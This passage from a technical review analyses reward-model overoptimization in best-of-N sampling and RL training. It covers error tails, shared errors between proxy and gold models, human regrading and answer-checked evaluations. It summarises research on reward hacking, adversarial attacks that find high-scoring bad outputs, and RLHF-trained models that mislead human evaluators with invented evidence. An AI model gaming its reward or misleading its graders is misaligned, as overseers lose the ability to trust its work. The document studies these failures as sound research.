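This argument assumes that quality, V, is normally distributed, but the upper bound assumes nothing about the shape of the proxy's errors. If quality had an exponential tail instead, the best of M draws would grow like log M rather than √(log M), and the experiment can hardly distinguish the two. Even if peak gains followed √(log M) exactly, a straight line in log M would reach an R² of 0.998 on ten proxies spaced like these. For the smallest proxies, the measured R² values were 0.992 and 0.990 with exact labels, and log M fitted slightly better with noisy labels. Paired tests did favor √(log M)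 for the two larger proxies when the labels were exact.

The gold scores were not normally distributed. Aouad and colleagues drew Q-Q plots for four test prompts, chosen without looking at the scores, and all four departed from the normal line, especially in the tails. Every sample had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. The formula therefore fits well even where its main assumption fails, so a good fit is weak evidence about the tail of V and even weaker evidence about the tail of X.

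### What the curves reveal about errors

There is a general reason why a gold curve constrains the errors so little. Let Q(u) be the average gold score of outputs at proxy-score rank u, where u runs from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The average gold score of the best-of-N winner is then

∫ N·u^(N−1)·Q(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

This formula uses only the average gold score at each rank. If Q is 0.5 near the top, the outputs there may all score 0.5, or half may score 10 and half −9. The errors are far larger in the second case, but the curve is the same.

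*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) starts by converting scores to ranks. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, takes outputs with both proxy and true scores and finds the N at which best-of-N gives the highest average true quality, without using the tail of the scores. The paper also states a theorem that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, this average either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once.

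That claim is too broad. In the earlier example that mixed narrow and wide normal errors, the winner's chance of being correct changes direction twice: it rises at first, is lower at N = 1,000 than at N = 50, and tends to 1 as N grows. The theorem holds for best-of-N if Q(u) changes direction at most once, which may well be common. Even then, a rise followed by a fall shows only that average quality drops near the top ranks.

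The gap between the proxy and gold curves is slightly more informative, because it is the average error of the selected output. It can't exceed the average largest error among N outputs. If errors are normal with standard deviation σ, the largest of 60,000 averages 4.3σ, so a wider gap would rule out normal errors. A narrower gap is consistent with either light or heavy tails, since the selected output need not be the one with the largest error.

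A single summary of error size has the same weakness. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model by its mean squared error ε² over the base policy's outputs. They prove that for any selection method there are cases in which it falls short of a good comparison policy by at least

¼·√(C·ε²),

where C, the coverage, is large if the comparison policy relies on outputs that the base policy rarely writes. With ε = 0.1 and C = 100, the shortfall can be at least 0.25, although a typical error is only 0.1. This is possible because a mean squared error of 0.01 could consist entirely of errors of size 1 on one output in 100, and those might be the very outputs that matter. In their experiments with an OpenAssistant reward model on grade-school mathematics, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, for several base policies. They measured that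 against correct answers, so it needed no gold model.

### Changing the tail and watching the gold score

Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-N, responds to the spacing of scores. Zhang and colleagues used a gold model to test how much. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a small proxy whose scores they had raised to the power 1, 6, 8 or 10, keeping the sign. The gold model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, was not used to train the proxy or the policy. With an ordinary KL penalty and a power above 1, the gold score rose and then collapsed while the proxy score kept rising. With their Rényi penalties, the gold score generally rose and levelled off.

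The ranking of outputs was the same at every power, so the different results came from the scale of the scores. But the power also changes how strict the penalty is. The eighth power turns a score of 2 into 256 and a score of 0.5 into 0.004, so a fixed penalty hardly restrains the pursuit of high scores. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of the tail itself.

In a second experiment, they trained a policy to attack a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, by feeding it token sequences directly, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the attack's scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's scores of the decoded text first rose and then fell. Such a tail is not necessarily heavy in the sense of the theorems, but the result suggests that a light-tailed sample from the base policy gives limited reassurance about scores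 under deliberate attack.

### Fitting a tail to the residuals

The gold-model design produces the data needed to measure the error tail directly. The test set of Aouad and colleagues has about a million outputs with both proxy and gold scores. A researcher could put the two scores on one scale, subtract the gold score from the proxy score, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest residuals for each prompt.

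The top 1 percent of 8,192 outputs is about 82 values. When ξ is near zero, the standard error of its estimate is 1/√82, or 0.11, so a 95 percent interval extends 0.22 either way. On a single prompt, that is usually precise enough to detect a tail like that of a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, but far too imprecise to distinguish an exponential tail from a slightly heavier one such as exp(−x^0.8).

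Pooling all 128 prompts gives about 10,500 exceedances and a nominal standard error of 0.01 for the shape parameter ξ. But the typical size of the proxy's errors varies between prompts, and mixing different scales can make the pooled tail look heavy. Suppose errors are exactly exponential on every prompt, and the decay rate varies between prompts according to a gamma distribution whose standard deviation is half its mean. The pooled errors then follow a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 0.25. A researcher would estimate ξ to be about twenty standard errors above zero and report a power law, although no single prompt has one. The nominal standard error would also be much too small, because about 4 of the 128 prompts would supply half of the pooled exceedances.

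It would be better to fit each prompt separately and average the 128 estimates. The average also has a standard error of about 0.01, and differences in scale between prompts don't affect it. Its main flaw is that fits to 82 values underestimate ξ by about 0.04 on average when ξ is near zero. Averaging across prompts doesn't remove this bias, but simulation could correct it. A spread clearly wider than 0.11 among the 128 estimates would indicate that the tail shape differs between prompts.

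A large residual is also not always dangerous. Gold scores in the four published samples had a longer tail on the low side. An output with a very low gold score and an ordinary proxy score has a large positive error, but best-of-N will never select it. Interpreting the fit would therefore require checking the proxy ranks of the outputs in the tail. The fit also could not describe errors rarer than about one in 8,192 outputs on a given prompt.

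*Best-of-Tails* and Li and colleagues both fit tails only to proxy scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) comes closest to a residual fit. It compares the scores of correct and incorrect answers, with 10,000 answers per problem. When V takes only two values, the scores within each group are the errors plus a constant, so this is nearly a comparison of residuals. The method works only for tasks with known answers.

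### Errors that both models share

The main objection to the whole method is that the gold model makes mistakes too, and the proxy may make the same ones. Suppose the proxy's error relative to what people would judge is C + A and the gold model's is C + B, where C is the part they share. The residual is then

(C + A) − (C + B) = A − B,

and C has vanished. If C had a Student-t distribution while A and B were normal and independent, the residuals would be exactly normal. Conversely, a large residual can mean that the gold model underrated a good reply.

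The riddle shows how this could happen. The gold model gave 0.55 to the wrong answer, a pothole, and 0.48 to the right answer, a sponge. Both models scored the wrong answer higher, so an analysis that treats the gold score as correct would count the choice at N = 30,000 as an improvement.

By design, the proxy learns from the gold model's labels, so it tends to pick up any systematic preferences they contain. Gao and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated. They also noted that the setup omits any mismatch between labels and what people want.

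Early work on ensembles met the same problem, because averaging k proxies shrinks the errors particular to each one but leaves the shared part C unchanged. Coste and colleagues (2024) reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that ensembles help. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) reported in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it, which is the result shared errors would produce.

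*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) shows how much results can depend on the choice of gold model. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to pick the better of two short stories, using Reddit votes as labels. It agreed with the votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs. They then used it to label data for proxies, also Qwen3 models, of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some proxies gave a verdict immediately, as the gold model did, and others reasoned in writing first. All of them output verdicts instead of scores, so the study provides win rates but no residuals to fit.

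The reasoning proxies agreed with the gold model more often than the immediate-verdict proxies did on human-written stories. Yet when both kinds were used to train policies, those trained with the immediate-verdict proxies reached a higher peak rating from the gold model in seven of eight matched settings. Raychev and colleagues suggest that the gold model and the immediate-verdict proxies may both fall back on preferences inherited from their original models when they judge the unfamiliar stories a trained policy writes. Part of the advantage would then come from these shared preferences. In one setting, 94 percent of the winning policy's stories began with the same line.

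Raychev and colleagues checked two of the settings with a different judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its own grading instructions. On the usual Elo scale, the gold ratings predict that the immediate-verdict side would win about 60 of the 80 comparisons. It won 42, or 52.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 42 to 63 percent. In the setting with the repeated opening line, it won 17 of 40. Raychev and colleagues call the check inconclusive, and it can't show which judge is more accurate. The second judge is another Qwen3 model that gives immediate verdicts, so it may share the first one's errors.

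## Having people regrade the highest-scoring outputs

Human judgments can serve as a check when a gold model may share the proxy's mistakes. People can grade only hundreds or thousands of outputs, so most of the grades should go to the outputs with the highest proxy scores. If researchers choose outputs at random instead, hardly any will score as high as the ones best-of-N selects.

### Where to spend the grades

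Suppose a researcher draws 100,000 outputs for one prompt and can have people grade 500 of them. A random 500 would include, on average, half an output from the top 100. But the best-of-1,000 winner comes from the top 100 about 63 percent of the time, and from the top 300 about 95 percent of the time, so the researcher grades all of the top 300 and takes small random samples from the rest. The table shows invented results.

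| Group by proxy score | Graded | Bad | Share of all outputs | Share of best-of-10 winners | Share of best-of-1,000 winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 300 | 300 | 60 | 0.3% | 3% | 95% |
| Next 9,700 | 100 | 5 | 9.7% | 62% | 5% |
| Other 90,000 | 100 | 10 | 90% | 35% | 0% |

Of the 500 graded outputs, 15 percent are bad, but this is not the rate for any of the policies. Weighting each group's rate of bad outputs by the group's share of all outputs gives 9.5 percent for the base policy. The other two columns of weights give 7 percent for best-of-10 and 19 percent for best-of-1,000. The drop at best-of-10 is within sampling error, but the rise to 19 percent is nearly three standard errors.

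These weights treat the rate of bad outputs as constant within each group. An exact version comes from Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*. Number M outputs from 1 (lowest score) to M (highest). A random group of N of them has output i as its winner with probability

C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each output's grade by this probability and adding up gives an unbiased estimate for best-of-N, and the same grades serve for every N. (Nakano and colleagues applied the formula to scores from a second reward model, which cost less than human grades.) The ranking has to stay within one prompt, because best-of-N never compares outputs across prompts.

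The grades can also describe some policies trained with a KL penalty. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, which a developer gets by replacing scores with ranks u. The best policy then weights each output by e^(u/β). At β = 0.001, 63 percent of its outputs come from the top 0.1 percent and its KL divergence is 5.9 nats, the same figures as for best-of-1,000. In the paper's calculations, a proxy that ranked only the top 10 percent of responses correctly came close to the best possible win rate at moderate divergences. The theory leaves out noise because it assumes that the score depends only on true quality. The experiments used GPT-4.1 as the judge.

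Even if graders find no failures among the highest-scoring outputs, some may remain. If 1 percent of the outputs in some region are failures, the chance of finding none in 300 grades is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent, so finding none rules out only failure rates above about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of grades, so ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 grades. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours of work.

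### Human preference as optimization increases

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used human judgments to study what happens when policies are optimized against a reward model past the point where it is useful. They trained several policies to summarize Reddit posts, using an early reward model and KL penalties of different strengths. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with summaries written by the people who posted.

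Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, human preference fell increasingly below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two became negatively correlated. The paper includes samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats, compared with 14 and 18 nats for its final policies. Best-of-N would need about 10¹⁰⁹ samples to reach a divergence of 250 nats. The summaries from this policy were long, poor and full of odd mannerisms, though they still gave the rough gist of the post.

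Labelers also judged best-of-N summaries, with N up to 2,048, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.6 nats from the starting model. At the same average reward, they found best-of-N summaries similar in quality to those from the trained policies, even though the trained policies had moved further from the starting model. This suggests that grading best-of-N winners can give some idea of what training against the same reward model would produce, at least within the range of scores that sampling reaches.

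Stiennon and colleagues also used people's judgments of optimized summaries to correct their reward model, as well as to measure its errors. The training data for their next reward model included about 8,300 comparisons in which both summaries came from a policy optimized against the previous reward model.

Nakano and colleagues found no decline, but they optimized less. Their model, WebGPT, was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and answered questions with references. People preferred its best-of-64 answers to its unselected answers 68 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gain of 0.75 on the Bradley–Terry scale. They preferred the best-of-64 answers to answers from human demonstrators using the same browser 56 percent of the time. Different judges, who saw no references, preferred the best-of-64 answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69 percent of the time.

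Best-of-64 has a KL divergence of only 3.2 nats. The second reward model predicted human preference well up to that point. Nakano and colleagues expected it to become too optimistic at large enough N, when selection would start to exploit its errors too. In both experiments, people judged the outputs of whole policies, so the results are average preferences rather than distributions of errors.

### Recent studies of high-scoring outputs

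Nobody appears to have published a study using the full design, which combines a large sample, human grades concentrated on the highest-scoring outputs, and weights that make the results represent the whole population. Some recent studies use parts of it.

The study closest to this format is *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains a model to write research questions. Annotators read 16 completions for each of 300 prompts to check whether the reward scores matched the actual quality. The reward model agreed with the annotators more than 70 percent of the time on each of three criteria. But we can learn little about the highest scores from an overall agreement rate, and 16 completions per prompt only allow testing up to best-of-16.

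Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for bad outputs with high scores instead of waiting for them to turn up. They used reinforcement learning to train an adversarial policy whose reward was

R₁ − λ·R₂,

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from another reward model, and λ is typically above 1. This reward applied only when R₁ was above the average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. An attack succeeded if the target scored the adversarial response above another response that the judge preferred.

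The targets were three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. Human judges and two language models, Llama 405B and DeepSeek-R1, assessed the results. The reported success rates were above 80 percent. Some of the winning responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

The 80 percent success rate shows that bad responses with high scores exist and that training can find them. It does not estimate how many of a base policy's top outputs are bad, because the adversarial policy learned to write such responses. A response also needed only an above-average score to count as a success, so the rate mixes moderately high scores with extreme ones. When Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial pairs to the training data each round, the attack stopped working after two rounds. Policies could then train for three times as many steps without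 signs of reward hacking.

In a side experiment, they trained two reward models that differed only in their random seeds and measured how the gap between the two models' scores correlated with a gold model's score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on adversarial ones, where the gaps were much larger. A researcher who can grade only a few outputs could therefore prioritize high-scoring ones on which reward models disagree strongly, but small disagreements wouldn't help them choose.

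### What bounded grades reveal about the tail

Human grades usually have a fixed range, so they cannot measure the size of extreme errors. Suppose people grade on a scale from 1 to 5 and the researcher subtracts the grades from unbounded proxy scores in the same units. Because the grades are bounded, the errors have the same tail as the scores, apart from a small shift. A tail index fitted to the errors would therefore describe only the scores, however carefully people had graded.

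The lowest grade on a scale covers everything from useless to disastrous. The highest can also cover a wide range, and the scale cannot separate the responses that receive it. On a 7-point scale, labelers gave the top overall grade to 45 percent of the summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' larger trained policy, compared with 20 percent before reinforcement learning. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80 percent of responses got the top rating of 5 after training on human feedback, while four kinds of misleading language became more common in a test on marketplace advice. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk*, annotators mostly used 1 and 5, so the five grades worked almost like a yes-or-no answer.

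Pairwise choices have a similar limit. If 300 people compare the same two outputs and all prefer the first, the true preference rate is probably above 99 percent, which corresponds to a quality gap of at least 4.6 on the Bradley–Terry scale. If 3,000 people all preferred the first, that minimum would rise only to 6.9.

Grades measure the share of bad outputs at each score rank, which is the more useful quantity for best-of-N. This share can also give some evidence about the shape of the tail if errors are independent of quality. In the earlier example with Student-t errors, 76 percent of outputs were correct near a score of 2.3 but only 60 percent at a score of 10. About 130 grades at each level would give an 80 percent chance of detecting this drop. Since one output in 800 scores above 10, a sample of 100,000 would supply enough of them. But light-tailed errors with a larger spread on bad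 outputs could equally cause a drop, so the grades would establish the harm without showing whether heavy tails caused it.

### Noisy graders

All of this assumes that the grades are right. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers carefully, and labelers agreed with the researchers on 77 percent of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 73 percent. Two labelers agreed on 71 percent of pairs from a supervised model and 60 percent of pairs from the policy optimized with human feedback, but with standard errors of 2.6 and 5.9 points, chance could explain the difference. The reward model's agreement with labelers also fell, from 70 to 62 percent, which is too large a drop to be chance.

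The optimized summaries may have been closer to each other in quality. *SoliReward* (2025), which builds reward models for video, points out that comparisons get noisy when two candidates are about equally good, and rating scales do on borderline cases. Outputs from the top of a ranking will often resemble each other, so comparing each with a fixed reference should work better than comparing them with one another. Collecting more grades can average out this noise, but not mistakes that graders tend to repeat.

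### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured such a tendency in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program.

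Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could refer to the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. For 250 questions, each group judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgments.

For the questions, the training reward came from either a general reward model or one built for the task. For programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

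| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

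Correctness hardly improved in any setting, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) gives the change for the first row as −1.8 points. In the second row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain the errors. The trained models' outputs contained more plausible invented evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The models' programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluator thought of.

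Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the training set-up in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens before giving it to the policy, although the passages average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. Because neither the policy nor the reward model could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, training could only make the answers more persuasive.

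Chandna and colleagues reran the first setting with full passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had fallen from about 52 to about 50 percent in the original set-up. When they went back to giving the policy shortened passages and the reward model none, but kept their other changes, accuracy barely improved but did not fall. Most of the gain in the full rerun therefore came from giving both models the full passages. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they rebuilt only one of the three settings. They found a milder version of the problem in the programming setting, where about a third of the prompts were cut short.

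Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that truncation is common in popular training software, and that hiding the passage imitates the situation of real graders, who have no time to check long documents. The first point may hold for small developers, but Wen and colleagues had presented their set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither choice.

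The critique concerns how the models became persuasive. It doesn't change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models than from the original ones. It is still unknown how often a reward model with access to the relevant text would favor such answers. It is also unknown whether they collect at the top of a base policy's ranking, because Wen and colleagues studied training, not best-of-N.

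### How missed errors change the arithmetic

If graders accept a share m of bad outputs and reject a share f of good ones, and the true share of bad outputs is p, the measured share is

p·(1 − m) + (1 − p)·f.

If we assume for simplicity that f = 0, finding no failures in 300 grades allows a true failure rate of up to 1 percent when m = 0. The limit rises to 1.9 percent when m = 0.479, the rate for programs after training, and to 3.4 percent when m = 0.702.

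A miss rate that rises with the proxy score is a bigger problem, because it can hide a decline in output quality. Suppose graders miss 29.6 percent of bad outputs in the ordinary range and 47.9 percent at the top. If 10 percent of ordinary outputs and 13.5 percent of top outputs are bad, graders will report 7 percent for both. Researchers could estimate m and f by mixing in outputs from tasks with checkable answers, but those outputs would also need high proxy scores.

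### Experts, more time and tools

One remedy is to use better graders and give them more time. In Wen and colleagues' question task, the correct answers came from three to five readers per question with no time limit, so careful reading can evidently settle such questions. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' time or skill, and they list this as a limitation. Experience alone was not enough, since the programmers still accepted nearly half of the wrong programs.

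Having several people grade each output helps only when each grader is more likely than not to be right. If five graders each independently miss 30 percent of bad outputs, their majority vote misses 16 percent, but if each misses 70 percent, the majority vote misses 84 percent. On the summaries, where single labelers were fairly reliable, a single labeler matched a researcher's choice 78 percent of the time, and a group of labelers matched it 84 percent of the time.

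Tools can make the grader's task easier. WebGPT's references let people check whether a source supports a claim, which is simpler than researching the claim from scratch. But labelers still had trouble spotting subtle fabrications, and Nakano and colleagues warned that the procedure rewards models for choosing references that look convincing. They suggested debate, in which models look for evidence on both sides. Wen and colleagues also mention written critiques, generated test cases and splitting a task into smaller parts, but note that researchers have rarely tested these aids on subtle, misleading errors.

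Wen and colleagues also tried automatic detection with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. On a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, the probe separated good programs from bad ones almost perfectly, scoring 99.3 percent on a measure where guessing gets 50. But it did little better than guessing on the models Wen and colleagues had trained themselves.

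## Checking top-ranked outputs against known correct answers

On mathematics and programming problems, a program can check an output by comparing its final answer with the right one or running tests on its code. Unlike a person, the program can't be misled by a persuasive wrong answer. These checks cost very little, so researchers can label every output, including the thousands that best-of-N discards. However, they measure quality narrowly, because each output counts only as right or wrong.

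### From score ranks to best-of-N

When V is 0 or 1, a tail index fitted to the errors describes little more than the tail of the scores. Researchers can instead use the curve Q(u) from the gold-model experiments, with the share of outputs at score rank u that are correct in place of their average gold score. Gui and colleagues call it the calibration curve and average it over prompts. They summarize the top of the curve by the tail excess,

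(1/(1 − τ)) · ∫ (Q(u) − μ) du, with u running from τ to 1,

where μ is the average quality of all outputs and τ is the rank at which the top band begins. If the tail excess is negative, a random pick from the top band is worse than a random pick from everything.

The formula that gives the quality of the best-of-N winner from this curve, which Khalaf and colleagues derived first, takes only a few steps to prove. Draw N outputs, whose ranks are then independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the first output has rank u, it wins when the other N − 1 all rank lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Its average contribution to the winner's quality is therefore the integral of Q(u)·u^(N−1). The other outputs contribute equally, so

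average quality of the winner = ∫ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

It follows that the winner's rank lies between a and b with probability b^N − a^N. Suppose that 40 percent of the outputs in the lower half of the ranking are correct, 80 percent of those between the median and the 99th percentile, and only 20 percent of those in the top 1 percent. The winner is then correct with probability

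0.4·0.5^N + 0.8·(0.99^N − 0.5^N) + 0.2·(1 − 0.99^N).

The probability that the highest-scored of N outputs is correct is 0.59 at N = 1, peaks at 0.76 at N = 6, and falls to 0.52 at N = 64 and 0.20 at N = 1,000. From N = 42 onward, a random pick would do better. Yet the reward model scores a random correct output above a random incorrect one 69.5 percent of the time. This rank accuracy would be 70.8 percent if the top 1 percent were as good as the outputs just below it, so an ordinary accuracy test would barely detect the defect. The result also depends on the width of the band, since the tail excess is −0.39 for the top 1 percent but +0.15 for the top 10 percent.

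Khalaf and colleagues built a similar case from 60,000 responses to one prompt. They made the proxy agree with the true reward except at the top, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. When this affected only the top 5 percent, responses chosen by a well-tuned softer selection rule had about 10 percent more true reward than those chosen by best-of-N, once N reached about 50.

With a finite pool, the integral becomes the count that Nakano and colleagues used for WebGPT. For example, a pool of five outputs might be, from lowest score to highest, wrong, wrong, right, right and wrong. The third output has the higher score in two of the ten pairs and the fourth in three, so best-of-2 is correct half the time. The same method gives 0.4 for N = 1, 0.4 for N = 3, 0.2 for N = 4 and 0 for N = 5. *V-STaR* (2024), which trains verifiers to pick out correct solutions, uses this count because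 repeated random draws take more computation and give a noisier estimate.

The calculation uses only the ranking of the scores. The top output in the small pool could score 5 or 5,000 without changing any of the five results. Calibration curves therefore avoid the problems that an arbitrary zero point or a stretched scale causes for tail indices. They are less informative about reinforcement learning, where the spacing between scores also matters.

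Gui and colleagues also work out what one more draw is worth. A new output changes the result only by outranking the current winner, and the average gain from going from N to N + 1 is

∫ u^N·(1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the change in the calibration curve at rank u. The weight u^N·(1 − u) is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so the fourth draw depends mostly on the curve around the 75th percentile and the hundredth on the curve around the 99th. They prove that, as N grows, the winner's average quality changes direction no more often than Q does. If Q has a single peak, a developer can safely stop at the first N where another draw doesn't help.

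### An early decline on school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found that accuracy declined at large N before most of the work on overoptimization in language models. They introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems. A version of GPT-3 wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and they labelled each solution correct or incorrect based on its final answer. They trained a verifier on these labels to predict whether a solution was correct. The verifier works like a reward model, except that it learns from correct answers instead of human preferences.

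With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy on new problems rose until N reached about 400 (a KL divergence of 5.0 nats), then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues used N = 100 for most of their other tests. They suggested that a wider search eventually finds solutions that fool the verifier, but they did not examine the winning solutions to confirm this. Still, the decline shows that overoptimization can occur even when the reward model isn't trained on fallible human judgments.

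### Four reward models on 256 answers per problem

Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. Four open reward models scored each answer twice, once with the question and once without it. Three were Skywork models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the fourth was a Tulu 3 model with 8 billion.

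A decline counted as supported only if accuracy peaked before N = 256 and the 95 percent interval for the loss from the peak to N = 256 lay entirely above zero. The intervals account for the peak being chosen after seeing the data. None of the eight combinations of reward model and problem set showed a supported decline when the reward model was given both question and answer. The largest estimated loss was 0.007, and the intervals rule out losses above 0.028. On MATH-500, accuracy with the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model was highest at the largest N tested.

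The only supported decline came from the Tulu model on MATH-500 when it received only the answers. To find out why, Gui and colleagues ran two more versions of the test. In one, they replaced every question with "[Question omitted]". In the other, they paired each answer with a question from a different problem.

| What the Tulu model saw | Rank accuracy | Tail excess, top 1% | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 256 (95% interval) |
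|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.741 | +0.054 | 64 | 0.005 (−0.012 to 0.022) |
| Answer only | 0.581 | −0.031 | 4 | 0.060 (0.032 to 0.088) |
| "[Question omitted]" and answer | 0.698 | +0.049 | 96 | 0.008 (−0.007 to 0.023) |
| Wrong question and answer | 0.613 | +0.023 | 16 | 0.010 (−0.014 to 0.034) |

The format of the answer-only version may explain much of the decline. It presented the answer as the user's message, but reward models learn from conversations in which the assistant gives the answer. The missing question is a less likely cause, because the placeholder hides the question just as completely and most of the loss disappears. Removing the question also caused no supported decline for the three Skywork models on MATH-500, or for any of the four models on GSM8K.

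The grading method may also have contributed to the 3.1-point shortfall at the top. Gui and colleagues found each final answer by looking for the box the model was supposed to draw around it. In the answer-only version, the top 1 percent of answers were 2.6 percentage points less likely than the rest to contain a box. In the version that included the question, they were 8.4 points more likely to contain one. If the grader marked answers without a box as wrong, missing boxes could account for a good part of the shortfall.

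The decline also starts well below the extreme scores. An exact calculation over all values of N gives a best N of 3, so the calibration curve turns near the 75th percentile. This reward model ranks answers only slightly better than chance, so it has problems throughout its range and provides only weak evidence about tails.

### Thirteen reward models on public data

Gui and colleagues ran a broader test on existing data from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024). The data covers five tasks: general knowledge, competition mathematics, graduate-level science, Python programming and following precise instructions. Each task has about 500 prompts, and one of four language models wrote all 32 responses to each prompt. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of the responses were correct. A reward model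 can gain or lose little on such prompts, so losses on this data should be larger than on an ordinary mix of prompts.

Gui and colleagues computed the tail excess over the top four of the 32 responses for all 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five tasks. It was negative in six, all in the programming task, MBPP-Plus. Frick and colleagues had already noted that many reward models over-optimize there.

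| Reward model on programming | Rank accuracy | Tail excess, top 4 of 32 | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Eurus-7B | 0.537 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |

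Only Eurus-7B shows the classic rise and fall with statistical support, and the interval for its loss is 0.018 to 0.100. For the first four models in the table, best-of-N never helps. Picking the program that Starling-7B scores highest out of 32 gives a working program 16.5 percentage points less often than picking at random. These four models have rank accuracies below 0.5, so they tend to score wrong programs above right ones overall, not just at the top. Reward models can do better on this task. In Frick and colleagues' own measurements, the best one scored the right program above the wrong one in 74 percent of pairs.

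These results also show that, on this task, the errors of Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B depend on correctness. Independent errors cannot make best-of-N worse than a random pick, and these three models' losses are too large to be chance. Because the losses depend only on ranks, rescaling the scores could not remove this dependence.

The top-ranked wrong programs look polished. They are about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to be valid Python and to contain a description of what the function does. They are also 13 percentage points more likely to come with explanation outside the code, and 13 points less likely to repeat examples or tests. Gui and colleagues don't claim that these differences cause the high rankings. The differences may partly reflect the instructions from Frick and colleagues, who asked the models to write explanatory comments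 because some had been producing nearly identical programs. Presentation may therefore have varied more than the code did.

The failures also depend on which language model wrote the programs. For Eurus-7B, the tail excess is +0.130 on programs by Llama-3-8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The sign also changes with the program-writing model for the other five reward models in the table. A developer therefore can't label a reward model safe or unsafe for code without testing it on programs from the model that will write the code.

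InternLM2-7B failed on code but was still useful as a reward model elsewhere. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to choose training examples for copies of Llama-3.1-8B, then collected 12,190 blind votes from users comparing the results. The copy trained on InternLM2-7B's choices came third of the nine. People also care about qualities such as clarity and tone, and a check against known correct answers counts any score given for them as error.

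### The same Starling model

The Starling-7B in the table is the same model that Kwa and colleagues tested. Their paper links to the published Starling-RM-7B-alpha, and the appendix of Gui and colleagues lists a model of the same name. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts by Llama looked light-tailed, and it is the worst of the 13 models at ranking right answers above wrong ones on programming problems.

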